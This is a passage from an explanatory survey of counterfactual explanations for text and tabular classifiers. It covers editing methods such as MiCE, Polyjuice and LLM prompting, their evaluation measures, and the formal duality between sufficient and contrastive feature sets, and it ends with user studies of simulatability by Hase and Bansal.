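First, the language model, T5, learns to write text that fits a given label. The program uses the classifier's gradients to score how much each word in a training review influences the label. It masks the highest-scoring words, between 20% and 55% of the total, and puts the label in front of the text. T5 is then trained to restore the missing words. It learns, for example, that a gap in a review marked "negative" is more likely to have held "awful" than "superb".

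To explain a prediction, the program masks the words with the highest gradient scores in the new review, but now puts the opposite label, the target, in front. T5 writes 15 different fillings, and the classifier labels each resulting text. If one of them gets the target label, the program tries a smaller mask; otherwise it tries a larger one. It tests four mask sizes, up to 55% of the words. If no text gets the target label, the program keeps the three that the classifier rated most likely to have it and edits those again, for at most three rounds. From the second round on, each round produces 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 candidate texts. A single IMDB review took about 15 seconds.

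With so many attempts, the program nearly always finds a counterfactual edit. The table compares the full method on IMDB with versions that lack one of its parts. The size of an edit is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the original.

| Version of MiCE | Reviews flipped | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 0.173 |
| Random masks while training the editor | 100% | 0.257 |
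| Editor without this training | 99.5% | 0.360 |
| No labels in front of the text | 99.4% | 0.369 |

A near-perfect flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a method works well. The gradient scores and the labels improve the method by making the edits about half as large. On multiple-choice reading questions, which are harder, the full method changed about a third of the text and flipped 92% to 95% of answers.

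With more than two classes, the explanation also depends on which alternative the user asks about. Ross and colleagues give the example of a question that asks where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" explains why the answer isn't "on the bed", and replacing "clean" with "dirty" explains why it isn't "in the laundry hamper". In their experiments, the program always targeted the second most probable answer.

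### Editing first and asking the classifier later

Polyjuice, a program by Wu and colleagues, generates its edits without using the classifier. It is a version of the language model GPT-2, further trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can choose one of eight control codes, such as "negation", "insert" or "quantifier", and mark the places to change with blanks. Given "It is great for kids", the negation code and a blank before "great", Polyjuice fills the blank with "not", whereas versions trained without the codes produced text such as "also". A filter then removes edits to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original sentence.

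Polyjuice generates its edits without the classifier, which is run only on the results. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore describes it as a generator of datasets that yields explanations only through filtering. Depending on the task, crowd workers gave 40% to 63% of the edits the same label as the original. *TIGTEC* (2023) criticizes Polyjuice for needing existing counterfactual pairs to learn from, which many tasks don't have.

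Polyjuice doesn't generate edits specifically to flip a prediction, so it also produces some that surprisingly leave the prediction unchanged. Wu and colleagues examined a classifier that detects duplicate questions. It predicted with 98.2% confidence that "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" duplicated another question about helping a depressed friend. SHAP gave "friend" a low weight, yet replacing it with "woman" changed the prediction to "not duplicate". SHAP gave "in depression" high weights, but replacing those words with "suicidal" didn't change the prediction. SHAP estimates weights by masking words, so the weights may not match the effect of replacing those words with others.

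### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can write counterfactuals without special training. The simplest method asks it to change a text as little as possible so that a given label applies. One variant first asks the model which words matter most. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) tried this variant with Llama3-8B on AG News, and for 64.5% of the articles the model listed some words that weren't in the article.

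They therefore used methods such as LIME and SHAP to find the words that were important to a small classifier, BERT, and put those words in the prompt. With the largest model they tried, Qwen2.5-72B, this made little difference on AG News. The flip rate was 21.5% with the model's own list of words and 17% to 25% with BERT's. Adding worked examples to the prompt, after checking that each one flipped BERT's output, raised the flip rate to between 39% and 77%.

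It is unclear what these percentages show about BERT, because Wang, Feldhus and colleagues had Qwen, the language model that wrote the edits, also judge whether the label had changed. BERT supplied the hints and checked the worked examples, but the final score doesn't depend on its output.

In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) count a flip when BERT, the model being explained, changes its label. A language model edits the text, BERT labels the result, and if the label hasn't changed, the language model tries again with feedback. The feedback can be BERT's confidence, a list of the words with the highest attributions, or the language model's own written criticism. The loop stops at the first flip because further rewriting sometimes undid it. With Llama-3.3-70B on AG News, a single request flipped the label of 42% of articles, and the loop with written criticism flipped 90%.

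Most of the benefit seems to come from trying again and checking, and little from the attributions. In one comparison using a smaller model, OLMo2-7B, random words replaced the important ones in the feedback. The table averages the reported flip rates for IMDB, AG News and the two parts of SNLI.

| Feedback after a failed edit | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| None, just another attempt | 75% |
| Random words | 80% |
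| Words chosen by an attribution method (four methods) | 75% to 79% |
| Classifier's confidence | 81% |

Pointing the language model to the most important words beat pointing it to the least important ones by only about 1%, with 11% fewer edits. Wang, Wang and Feldhus suggest this is probably because language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words. In MiCE, by contrast, the editor can change only what the program has masked. Attributions might help more with a language model that kept to the listed words. For now, the choice of edits mostly reflects what the language model associates with a different label, and the explained model is used at the end to check whether the label changed.

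### Four measures that pull against each other

Treviso and colleagues list four properties that researchers want from counterfactual examples.

*Validity* means that the edit changes the label. Researchers report validity as the share of edited texts that get a different label or the target label, so the figure depends on which classifier assigns the labels.

*Closeness* means that the edit is small. Researchers usually measure it with the edit size in the MiCE table above, which is the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the original. Inserting "not" into "It is great for kids" gives 1/5 = 0.2. The value can exceed 1 when a program adds a lot of text. One prompting method in *FitCF* reached 2.1 on AG News, more than two edits per word of the original article. Some researchers instead compare the meanings of the two texts by using a language model to turn each into a list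 of numbers and measuring the angle between the lists.

*Fluency* means that the result reads like normal text. The common measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model gives each word a high probability based on the words before it. If GPT-2 gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50.

*Diversity* means a method produces varied edits. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences the generated texts share, so a lower score means more variety.

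Fluency is the hardest of these to measure well. Short film reviews in SST2 have an average perplexity of 310, while some of the edited versions in *FitCF* score about 150. The lower perplexity means the edited text is more predictable, but not necessarily more natural. Treviso and colleagues found that some of their machine-edited reviews had lower perplexity than human-edited ones, although people rated the human edits as more natural. Ross and colleagues avoid rewarding bland text by dividing the edited text's score by the original's and aiming for a ratio of 1.

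Improving one property of a counterfactual example usually worsens another. Treviso and colleagues ran a modified MiCE on IMDB, first with its search for the smallest mask and then with fixed masks.

| Mask | Validity | Size of edit | Perplexity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest found by search | 72% | 0.20 | 77 | 74 |
| 30% of words | 77% | 0.39 | 79 | 50 |
| 50% of words | 83% | 0.65 | 90 | 21 |

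Larger masks let the editor make the whole review agree with the new label and allow more varied edits, but the resulting text has less in common with the original. Small masks preserve more of the original but leave contradictions, like the 4/10 at the end of a glowing review.

The 72% isn't directly comparable to the 100% reported by Ross and colleagues, who counted how often edits flipped the explained classifier's prediction. Treviso and colleagues instead checked the new label against a separate classifier's prediction, as a stand-in for the true label. They also replaced the explained classifier and turned off a filter, so the gap has more than one cause. But an edit that exploits a quirk of one classifier will naturally fail to change another's prediction, and that isn't necessarily a fault in an explanation.

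The right trade-off depends on the purpose. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) wanted training data, and argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce only simplistic changes. Their program makes larger, more natural edits, and in some settings classifiers learned more from these than from edits written by people. Someone trying to work out why a classifier changed its output needs minimal edits, because every additional change is another possible cause.

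### What one edit establishes

One counterfactual example gives the user two inputs with different outputs. It shows only that at least one of the changes between the inputs mattered, and that the decision boundary, which separates inputs with one output from inputs with another, lies somewhere between them.

An edit that changes several words doesn't show which of them mattered. Ross and colleagues describe a reading comprehension question about Mark, who thanks a pilot for "those two trips" and explains that he means his first and his last. The classifier wrongly answered that Mark had flown twice. An edit that made it answer "only once" replaced "trips" with "tricks" in two places and also reworded Mark's last line. Ross and colleagues infer that Mark's joke had confused the classifier. That is a sensible guess, but any one of these changes might have been enough.

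They acknowledge that their edits aren't strictly minimal, which would mean that no part of an edit flips the output on its own. Checking this takes a lot of computation, because an average IMDB edit changes about 40 words, and 40 separate changes have about a trillion subsets. Undoing one change at a time takes only 40 checks but can mislead. Suppose the three-word classifier labels a review positive because it contains "great" and "acting", and an edit deletes both. Restoring either word alone leaves the output negative, so neither deletion looks necessary, although the edit needs at least one of them to flip the output.

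A different edit would often have worked too. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review and measured the overlap between their edits, as a share of all the positions that either had changed. The overlap averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. Similarly, in 76 reviews where a human edit had flipped the classifier, MiCE's edits were of similar size but covered only 30% of the words that people had changed.

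Features that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have affected the prediction. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. Those for the three white students changed only the exam score. The same network made all five predictions, so a white student would be wrong to conclude that race played no part, an inference Wachter and colleagues warn against.

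When an input has many possible counterfactuals, one remedy is to show several. Starting the search from different random inputs leads to different solutions, and a loan applicant can then pick a change that is within reach. A large set can also correct a false impression of a model drawn from a single case. Wu and colleagues found a sentence pair where adding "n't" changed a classifier's output to "contradiction" but adding "not" didn't. Over 895 sentence pairs, the two forms flipped the output equally often, in about 43% of cases. Replacing "a" or "the" with "no" flipped it in 93%. A large set can also confirm a suspicion, as when Ross and colleagues tested theirs about film ratings by counting words across 902 small edits. Of the five words that MiCE removed most disproportionately to make a review negative, four were ratings (10/10, 8/10, 7/10 and 9).

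Users can't read hundreds of edits for every prediction, though, so Wu and colleagues propose showing the attributions with the few edits that most contradict them. To check that such edits would tell people something new, they had 13 graduate students study the duplicate-question classifier using SHAP scores and up to ten edits of their own per example. The students then predicted its output on edits chosen to be surprising and got 45% wrong, close to guessing. Because the edits were chosen this way, the error rate doesn't measure how well the students understood the classifier in general, but it does show how little they could infer from the edits they had tried. One student had replaced "help" with "play with" in the question about the depressed friend and seen the output change to "not duplicate". The student expected the same when "find" replaced "help", but the output stayed "duplicate".

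## Sufficient and necessary features: why the two explanations answer different questions

Suppose a review contains "great", "acting" and "moving", so the three-word classifier labels it positive. A rationale might consist of "moving" alone, because that word is enough for a positive label. A counterfactual example might delete "great" and "moving", because the review then becomes negative. Both explanations are correct, though they identify different words. For classifiers that take a fixed list of features, a theorem gives the exact relationship between the two kinds of explanation.

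### Sets that fix the prediction and sets that can change it

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, describe both kinds of explanation as sets of features. A *sufficient set*, which they call an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive set* is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when their values change and all the other features stay the same.

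Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, writes the two conditions as formulas. Let $v$ be the input, $c$ its prediction and $\kappa$ the classifier. A set of features $X$ fixes the prediction if

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

In words, every input that agrees with $v$ on all the features in $X$ gets the prediction $c$. A set $Y$ can change the prediction if

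$$\exists x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

In words, some input that differs from $v$ only in features in $Y$ gets a different prediction. The set $Y$ is minimal if removing any feature from it makes this condition fail.

The review with all three words has two sufficient sets, {moving} and {great, acting}, and two contrastive sets, {great, moving} and {acting, moving}. Deleting only one of the sufficient sets doesn't change the prediction, because the other remains.

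Some papers call contrastive sets "necessary reasons", but no single word is necessary in this example. If "acting" stays, the review remains positive only if at least one of "great" and "moving" stays too. A feature is necessary on its own only when it forms a contrastive set of size one.

### Each list determines the other

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every sufficient set is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, and that the same holds with the two kinds of set swapped. In the example, {moving} overlaps both contrastive sets because both contain "moving". The set {great, acting} overlaps one through "great" and the other through "acting".

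The proof starts from the fact that the two formulas are opposites. If changing the features in a set can't alter the prediction, the features outside that set determine it, and vice versa.

A set $X$ that fixes the prediction must share at least one feature with every contrastive set. If $X$ shared no feature with some contrastive set, someone could change the prediction by altering only that set and leaving $X$ as it was, so $X$ would not fix the prediction.

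Suppose that $X$ does not fix the prediction. Then changing the features outside $X$ can change the prediction, so those features include a contrastive set that $X$ doesn't overlap. $X$ therefore fixes the prediction exactly when it overlaps every contrastive set, and the sufficient sets are the minimal sets that do so. Swapping the roles of sufficient and contrastive sets proves the other half.

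Ignatiev and colleagues derive the result in a few lines from Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty machines. When a machine's output contradicts its design, a *conflict* is a minimal set of components that can't all be working, and a *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the output. Every diagnosis includes at least one component from every conflict. Marques-Silva translates this to classifiers by treating each feature as a component that "works" if it keeps its original value, and a prediction other than $c$ as the faulty output. The conflicts are then the sufficient sets, and the diagnoses are the contrastive sets.

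A feature therefore belongs to some sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set. The full lists of both kinds of set contain the same features, the ones that matter to the prediction, and differ only in how they group them. It also follows that a feature forms a contrastive set by itself if and only if it occurs in every sufficient set.

### What a reader learns from one of each

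Most readers see at most one explanation of each kind. The table shows which of the classifier's eight outputs a reader can deduce from one sufficient set, and from one contrastive set, for the review with all three words.

| Words in the review | Output | Deducible from sufficient set {moving} | Deducible from contrastive set {great, moving} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | negative | no | no |
| "great" | negative | no | no |
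| "acting" | negative | no | yes |
| "great", "acting" | positive | no | yes |
| "moving" | positive | yes | no |
| "great", "moving" | positive | yes | no |
| "acting", "moving" | positive | yes | yes |
| All three | positive | yes | yes |

The sufficient set determines the model's output for the four inputs that contain "moving". The contrastive set also determines the output for four inputs. The full review is positive, deleting both "great" and "moving" must make it negative, and deleting only one of them must leave it positive, because otherwise the set would not be minimal. Two of these four inputs lack "moving", so the two explanations together determine the output for six of the eight inputs.

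The output stays positive when only "moving" is deleted. A reader who knows only that {moving} is sufficient may expect it to flip, because they have taken "if the review contains 'moving', it is positive" to mean "only if". By the theorem, every contrastive set contains "moving", so no edit can flip this review without deleting that word. But the reader can't tell from the sufficient set which other word must also be deleted.

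Someone who knows only the contrastive set {great, moving} is likely to make a different mistake and assume that "acting" is irrelevant, because the edit doesn't change it. Deleting "acting" and "moving" instead would also have flipped the output.

The count of six assumes that the reader knows the contrastive set is minimal. An ordinary counterfactual example gives only the outputs for the original and edited inputs. Together with {moving}, those two outputs settle five. Five is more realistic, since programs that edit text rarely check that every change was needed.

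Even the full lists of sufficient and contrastive sets determine the labels of only seven of the eight possible reviews, leaving out the one with none of the three words. A classifier that labelled that review positive but otherwise followed the same rule would have the same sufficient and contrastive sets for the review with all three words. So even for a classifier this small, explanations of a single prediction can't always determine how it labels every review.

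### Complementary because nobody reads the whole list

The theorem implies that someone who has every sufficient set can work out every contrastive set without running the classifier again. The second list therefore adds no information, which seems at first to count against calling the two kinds of explanation complementary.

But the lists can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues computed all the sets for every prediction in six tabular datasets, using models made of many small decision trees. Predictions had an average of 59 sufficient sets and 67 contrastive sets in a dataset of German credit applications, but only 1.8 and 2.0 in a lending dataset. A loan applicant who receives one of 59 sufficient sets can deduce that every contrastive set overlaps it, but can't deduce any contrastive set in full, so seeing one would give the applicant new information. The two kinds of explanation complement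 each other because people see only one or two sets of each kind.

A program can use longer lists. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from machine-generated ones. For a real 6, many of the contrastive sets were single pixels near the edge of the image, so changing any one of them would change the prediction. The generated digits often had a few grey pixels at the edge, which real digits seldom have, and the classifier evidently relied on this difference. SHAP also gave edge pixels high scores, but the scores alone didn't make clear why those pixels mattered.

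### Where the theorem stops

The theorem applies only when the prediction may change to *any* other class. If a user asks why the classifier didn't choose one particular alternative, the contrastive sets for that question are not dual to the sufficient sets. By the same proof, they are dual to the minimal sets of features that rule out that alternative. The two questions are equivalent when there are only two classes, but MiCE, the editing program described earlier, always targeted the second most probable answer on questions with several options. Its edits therefore correspond to a different "why" question from the one a sufficient set answers.

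The theorem also requires sets that fix the prediction. A learned rationale isn't guaranteed to do this, since changing a hidden word can change the selection. A good sufficiency score in ERASER shows only that the rationale is enough when the other words are missing.

The full requirement is almost impossible to meet for text. Suppose a rationale consists of "terrible" and "pure trash", and someone may replace all the other words in the review. They could write "Only a fool would call this terrible or pure trash", and a good classifier should change its label. A sufficient set might need to include nearly the whole review to keep the prediction the same under every possible rewrite.

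Sometimes even the whole review isn't a sufficient explanation. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reviews, "great", which is positive, and "not great", which is negative. If an explanation can be any passage of the input, the longest possible explanation of the first review is "great", which also occurs in the second. This can't happen with a table of fixed columns, where one complete row never contains another. The three-word classifier avoids this problem for the same reason, since its input is always three yes-or-no answers.

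Weinbauer and colleagues checked ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment for items that were part of a differently labelled item, and found at least one in nine of the datasets. No classifier that reproduces the labels in those nine datasets can have a sufficient explanation for every input. Counting the conflicting items can understate the problem. In a dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of items were part of a differently labelled one, but removing all the conflicts would have required relabelling 82% of them.

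A common way around this is to require only that the prediction stay the same when the unselected parts are deleted. Every input has an explanation that meets this weaker standard, because selecting the whole input always meets it. But Weinbauer and colleagues identify tasks where such explanations carry no information about the classifier.

The definitions also let every feature change independently. That suits a table of yes-or-no answers, but it allows contradictory inputs, such as the altered medical record described earlier. A sufficient set may then need extra features just to keep the prediction the same for combinations that never occur. Restricting the definition to realistic inputs can therefore give shorter sufficient sets, but someone first has to specify which inputs are realistic.

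### Counterfactuals that guarantee a change

A contrastive set gives a much weaker guarantee than a sufficient set. Some new values for its features will change the prediction, but others may not. For example, replacing "terrible" with "awful" changes a feature but not the prediction.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, add what is missing. Their explanations name the features to change, the new values, and the features that must keep their old values for the change to work. All remaining features may then take any value. The rule in their running example is the same as that of the three-word classifier. Applied to a review that contains only "great", and is therefore negative, it gives two explanations:

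- Adding "acting" makes the review positive as long as "great" stays, whether or not "moving" occurs.
- Adding "moving" makes the review positive whatever happens to the other two words.

A plain contrastive set would hide this difference, because {acting} and {moving} look equally good.

The guarantee also raises the earlier count of outputs that a reader can deduce. Deleting "great" and "moving" from the review with all three words gives a negative label whether or not "acting" stays, so the review with none of the words must be negative. A reader who also knows that {moving} is sufficient can now deduce seven of the eight outputs.

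Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva computed these explanations for 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 27 features on average. The table gives the average number of features in each kind of set.

| Set | Tree models | Small neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set | 9.0 | 19.7 |
| Contrastive set | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Contrastive set plus the features that must stay fixed | 10.2 | 22.6 |

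Contrastive sets look far simpler than sufficient sets, mostly because they guarantee less. The 2020 paper suggested that users might prefer them for this simplicity. As the bottom row shows, a counterfactual that guarantees its result takes about as many features to state as a sufficient set does. On the neural networks, 22% of the guarantees initially covered only one input, no more than an ordinary counterfactual example covers.

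These explanations usually changed no more features than DiCE, a popular program that searches for several varied counterfactuals. This held in 87% of cases on tree models and 80% on neural networks. An off-the-shelf version of the search by Wachter and colleagues changed about 20 features on average, although its use of absolute differences is meant to leave most features unchanged. The comparison shows that a user can't count on that search for a short list of changes, but it doesn't rank the methods fairly, because the search minimises the total size of the changes and not their number.

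### Measuring degrees of sufficiency and necessity

Exact sets are out of reach for most large models, so several researchers have replaced yes-or-no conditions with scores. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use programs that generate counterfactuals to score single features. To measure necessity, they let the program change only that feature and record the share of requested counterfactuals it finds. To measure sufficiency, they compare two searches:

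$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{found when anything may change}}{\text{requested}} - \frac{\text{found when the feature stays fixed}}{\text{requested}}$$

In the review with all three words, "moving" has a necessity of 0, because changing it alone never flips the output. Its sufficiency is 1 if the program has to find one counterfactual, because the search succeeds when any words may change but fails when "moving" must stay the same.

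Mothilal and colleagues tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 200 cases from each of three income and credit datasets. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, the necessity of the top three never exceeded 50% and was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost all the requested counterfactuals. The top features' sufficiency was close to zero in the German credit and income data. In the third dataset, the dominant feature was the grade that a lender had already assigned to each loan. Changing it was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but even its sufficiency was below 20%.

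The scores are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they look. The comparison on the German data is between one feature and seventeen, and seventeen features offer far more ways to change a prediction. When the program has to find eight counterfactuals, a yes-or-no feature can score at most 12.5%, because it has only one other value and repeats don't count. A single feature is also likely to have a low sufficiency score if sufficient sets contain nine features on average, as they did for the tree models in the 2026 experiments. However, fixing all of the top three features together also gave low sufficiency, which is a reason not to assume that a short list of "important" features guarantees the prediction.

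Mothilal and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP mostly track sufficiency and that counterfactual methods track necessity. Their simplest example is a model that outputs 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \ge 0.5$, with both features equal to 1. LIME and SHAP give $x_1$ much more weight because its coefficient is larger. But reducing either feature alone can flip the output, $x_1$ to 0.88 or $x_2$ to 0.49. So {$x_1$} and {$x_2$} are both contrastive, and the only sufficient set contains both features. Neither kind of set gives a reason to rank $x_1$ far above $x_2$.

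They take disagreement between the two families of methods as confirmation that the families are complementary. In the German data, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. But the two counterfactual methods disagreed with each other more than one of them disagreed with LIME and SHAP. In a model of hospital admissions, LIME ranked patients' complaints first and SHAP ranked demographic features first, though both are attribution methods. Methods can disagree because they answer different questions or because their results are unstable, and these comparisons don't separate the two causes.

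Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, score sets of features instead of single ones. For a condition $c$ and an output $y$, they define

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(f(z) = y \mid c(z) = 1), \qquad \text{necessity} = P(c(z) = 1 \mid f(z) = y)$$

Here $z$ is an input drawn from a chosen distribution, and $c(z) = 1$ means $z$ meets the condition. Sufficiency is the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the output, and necessity is the share of inputs getting the output that meet the condition.

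If all eight inputs to the three-word classifier are equally likely, the condition "contains 'moving'" has a sufficiency of 1, since all four such inputs are positive. Its necessity is 4/5, because the fifth positive input contains only "great" and "acting". The condition "contains 'great' and 'acting'" has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/5. Together the two conditions cover all five positive inputs.

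This necessity is a different quantity from the one that Mothilal and colleagues measure. Judea Pearl's work on causation gives a third: the fraction of positive reviews containing "moving" that would become negative without it, which here is three out of four. The necessity of "moving" is therefore 0.8, 0.75 or, for the one review with all three words, 0, depending on which quantity is used. Two papers that report a feature as necessary may therefore be using different definitions.

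Watson and colleagues also tried their method on very short film reviews. A recurrent network wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was sufficient for the positive label, and replacing any one of them with "plate" changed the label to negative. This fits the duality theorem, since three one-word contrastive sets imply a single sufficient set containing all three words.

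Watson and colleagues' second example doesn't fit this duality. For "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", which the network labelled negative, "choose" counted as sufficient by itself, yet replacing "even" counted as enough to flip the output. With exact sets this is impossible, because if "choose" fixed the label, no change to "even" could alter it. But they accept a set whose estimated probability passes a chosen threshold, and the duality doesn't carry over to such sets.

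Their method has to go through every subset of the features. This is feasible for ten words, which have 1,024 subsets, but not for a full review. For emails, they treated the sender, the subject line and other parts as single features. They regard this as an advantage, since people can't use explanations with dozens of parts.

A probabilistic theory may still cover both kinds of explanation. Bassan, Huang and Katz show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) that sufficient and contrastive sets both minimise the same probabilistic function, according to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026).

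### One haemorrhage or all of them

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) asks what lies between the two kinds of set. It calls a set sufficient if fixing its features and averaging over the others keeps the model's output close to the original. It calls a set necessary if averaging over the set's own features, with the rest fixed, brings the output close to the model's average output. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 then combines the two distances:

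$$\alpha \cdot (\text{distance from original output}) + (1 - \alpha) \cdot (\text{distance from average output})$$

The first distance applies when the set is kept and the second when it is removed. At $\alpha = 1$ the program searches only for a sufficient set, and at $\alpha = 0$ only for a necessary one. For values in between, it searches for a small set that is both.

One experiment used a network that detects haemorrhages in brain scans. In the examples shown, the sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, because one was enough for a positive result. The necessary sets included parts of every haemorrhage. A doctor who assumed the sufficient set showed all the bleeding would miss some of it.

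A second network judged whether people in photographs were smiling. The sufficient set was the mouth. But when a program removed only the mouth and generated new ones to fit the rest of the photograph, it drew smiles, because the dimples and eyes still indicated a smile. The necessary set therefore had to include the dimples and eyes as well as the mouth. When the program replaced all of these features, half of the generated faces no longer smiled.

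Both cases resemble {moving} in the three-word review. One piece of evidence is enough, but a second would do the same job, so an explanation that shows only the first doesn't show how hard the prediction is to change. "Necessary" has a weaker meaning here, however. A contrastive set can, by definition, change the label, but masking the haemorrhages in one of the scans left the network's output at about 0.64, the same as for an average image, which would still be a positive result at a cut-off of 0.5.

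### Whether each explanation belongs to one test

Treviso and colleagues pair rationales with forward simulation and counterfactual examples with counterfactual simulation. The logic supports part of this pairing.

A sufficient set applies to inputs much further from the original than a contrastive set does. If a classifier has $n$ yes-or-no features, a sufficient set of size $k$ determines the output for $2^{n-k}$ inputs. A contrastive set of size $m$ determines it for only $2^m$, all within $m$ changes of the original. With 20 features, a sufficient set of three covers 131,072 inputs and a contrastive set of two covers four. The difference doesn't show in the three-word example, where both numbers are four. A forward test uses new inputs that may look nothing like the explained one, so a sufficient set is much more likely to apply to them.

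Even so, 131,072 inputs are only an eighth of the total, and a sufficient set of nine features would cover only one input in 512. On most new inputs, the simulator has to guess using whatever rule they inferred from the explanation, and sufficiency gives rationales no advantage there. In the earlier comparison of rationales, the simulator who saw only "moving" and the one who saw "great" and "moving" inferred different rules but predicted the same number of outputs correctly, so forward simulation would give the two rationales the same score.

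The editing test separates the two simulators because only the second finds an edit that works. A successful edit must change at least one feature in any sufficient set, but a single such set doesn't show how much of it to change unless it contains just one feature. Even then, features outside the set may have to change too. A contrastive set, together with its new values, is itself a successful edit. This is the strongest logical support for the pairing.

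The pairing fails for the changed-input test. When an edit leaves a sufficient set untouched, the simulator can be certain that the output stays the same. A contrastive set helps most when the edit makes the changes that the set describes. Hase and Bansal had half of their altered inputs keep the original prediction, and the right answer on those items is "no change", which is the kind of answer a sufficient set can supply. A simulator with both explanations could answer items that it could not answer with either one alone.

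This argument assumes that the feature sets are exact and that the simulator draws only valid conclusions from them. Rationales learned from data are not exact, and people shown "moving" as a rationale may well infer that the prediction holds only if that word is present. User studies would therefore have to test whether the pairing holds for human readers.

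## User studies of both tests

Hase and Bansal gave people the same five kinds of explanation in a forward test and a counterfactual test, so their results can show whether an explanation helps people more in one test than in the other. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded two for low scores on a screening test and one for finishing implausibly fast. They tested ten others again with a different dataset and explanation. The study produced 39 usable sessions and 2,166 answers.

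### Five explanations in two tests

In each session, a participant predicted a classifier's outputs for either film reviews or census records, with one kind of explanation. Two of the five kinds were LIME's weighted features and Anchor's rules. The other three were:

- *Prototype*, a neural network that gives each input the class of the most similar stored example. Its explanation shows that example and up to six features that made the two similar.
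- *Decision Boundary*, the closest of the five to a counterfactual example. A program generates variants of the input, picks the one that gets a different output with the fewest changes, and shows the changes one at a time with the classifier's score after each.
- *Composite*, which combines the other four because Hase and Bansal expected them to provide complementary information.

The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when participants had explanations, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval. The dataset columns pool both tests, and the test columns pool both datasets. Without explanations, participants got 69.7% right in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test.

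| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

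Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's gain of 11.25 points on census records (p = .014) and Prototype's gain of 9.53 points in the counterfactual test (p = .032). If no explanation had any effect, about one comparison in 20 would pass the .05 significance threshold by chance. The confidence intervals are wide because each combination of dataset and explanation had only about four sessions. For Decision Boundary in the counterfactual test, the interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 14, which is too wide to tell whether the explanation is useless or very good.

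Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME helped users in both tests on census records, but the published figure pools the two tests, so most of the gain could have come from one of them.

Even Prototype's apparent success on one test and not the other could be chance, because the gap between its two results is 12.2 points and the margin of error is roughly 12.8 if the results are treated as independent. Prototype is also itself a classifier, so its participants were predicting the outputs of a different network from the one that LIME, Anchor and Decision Boundary explained.

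Participants could look at the explanation while answering in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test, so memory may also have affected the results. Every explanation method except LIME did better in the counterfactual test, and Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype's explanations may help only when people see them next to the input. An advantage in the counterfactual test may therefore be unrelated to counterfactual reasoning.

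None of the five explanations was a selective rationale, but an Anchor rule is close to a sufficient set, since it lists words that almost guarantee the output. If rationales suit forward simulation and counterfactual examples suit counterfactual simulation, as Treviso and colleagues propose, Anchor should beat Decision Boundary in the forward test and lose to it in the counterfactual test. Anchor did better in both, by 1.8 points in the forward test and 3.2 in the counterfactual test. These differences are much too small to refute the pairing, but they don't support it either.

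One test item suggests why a counterfactual example may not help people predict the output for a different edit. For the review of a "bittersweet film", Decision Boundary showed that the output turned negative when "bittersweet", "form" and "rich" became "sappy", "link" and "unique". Participants had to predict the output for a version with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" instead. Hase and Bansal point out that it is hard to tell whether the two edited reviews are alike in the ways that affect the classifier's output.

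### Reasoning about a change takes longer

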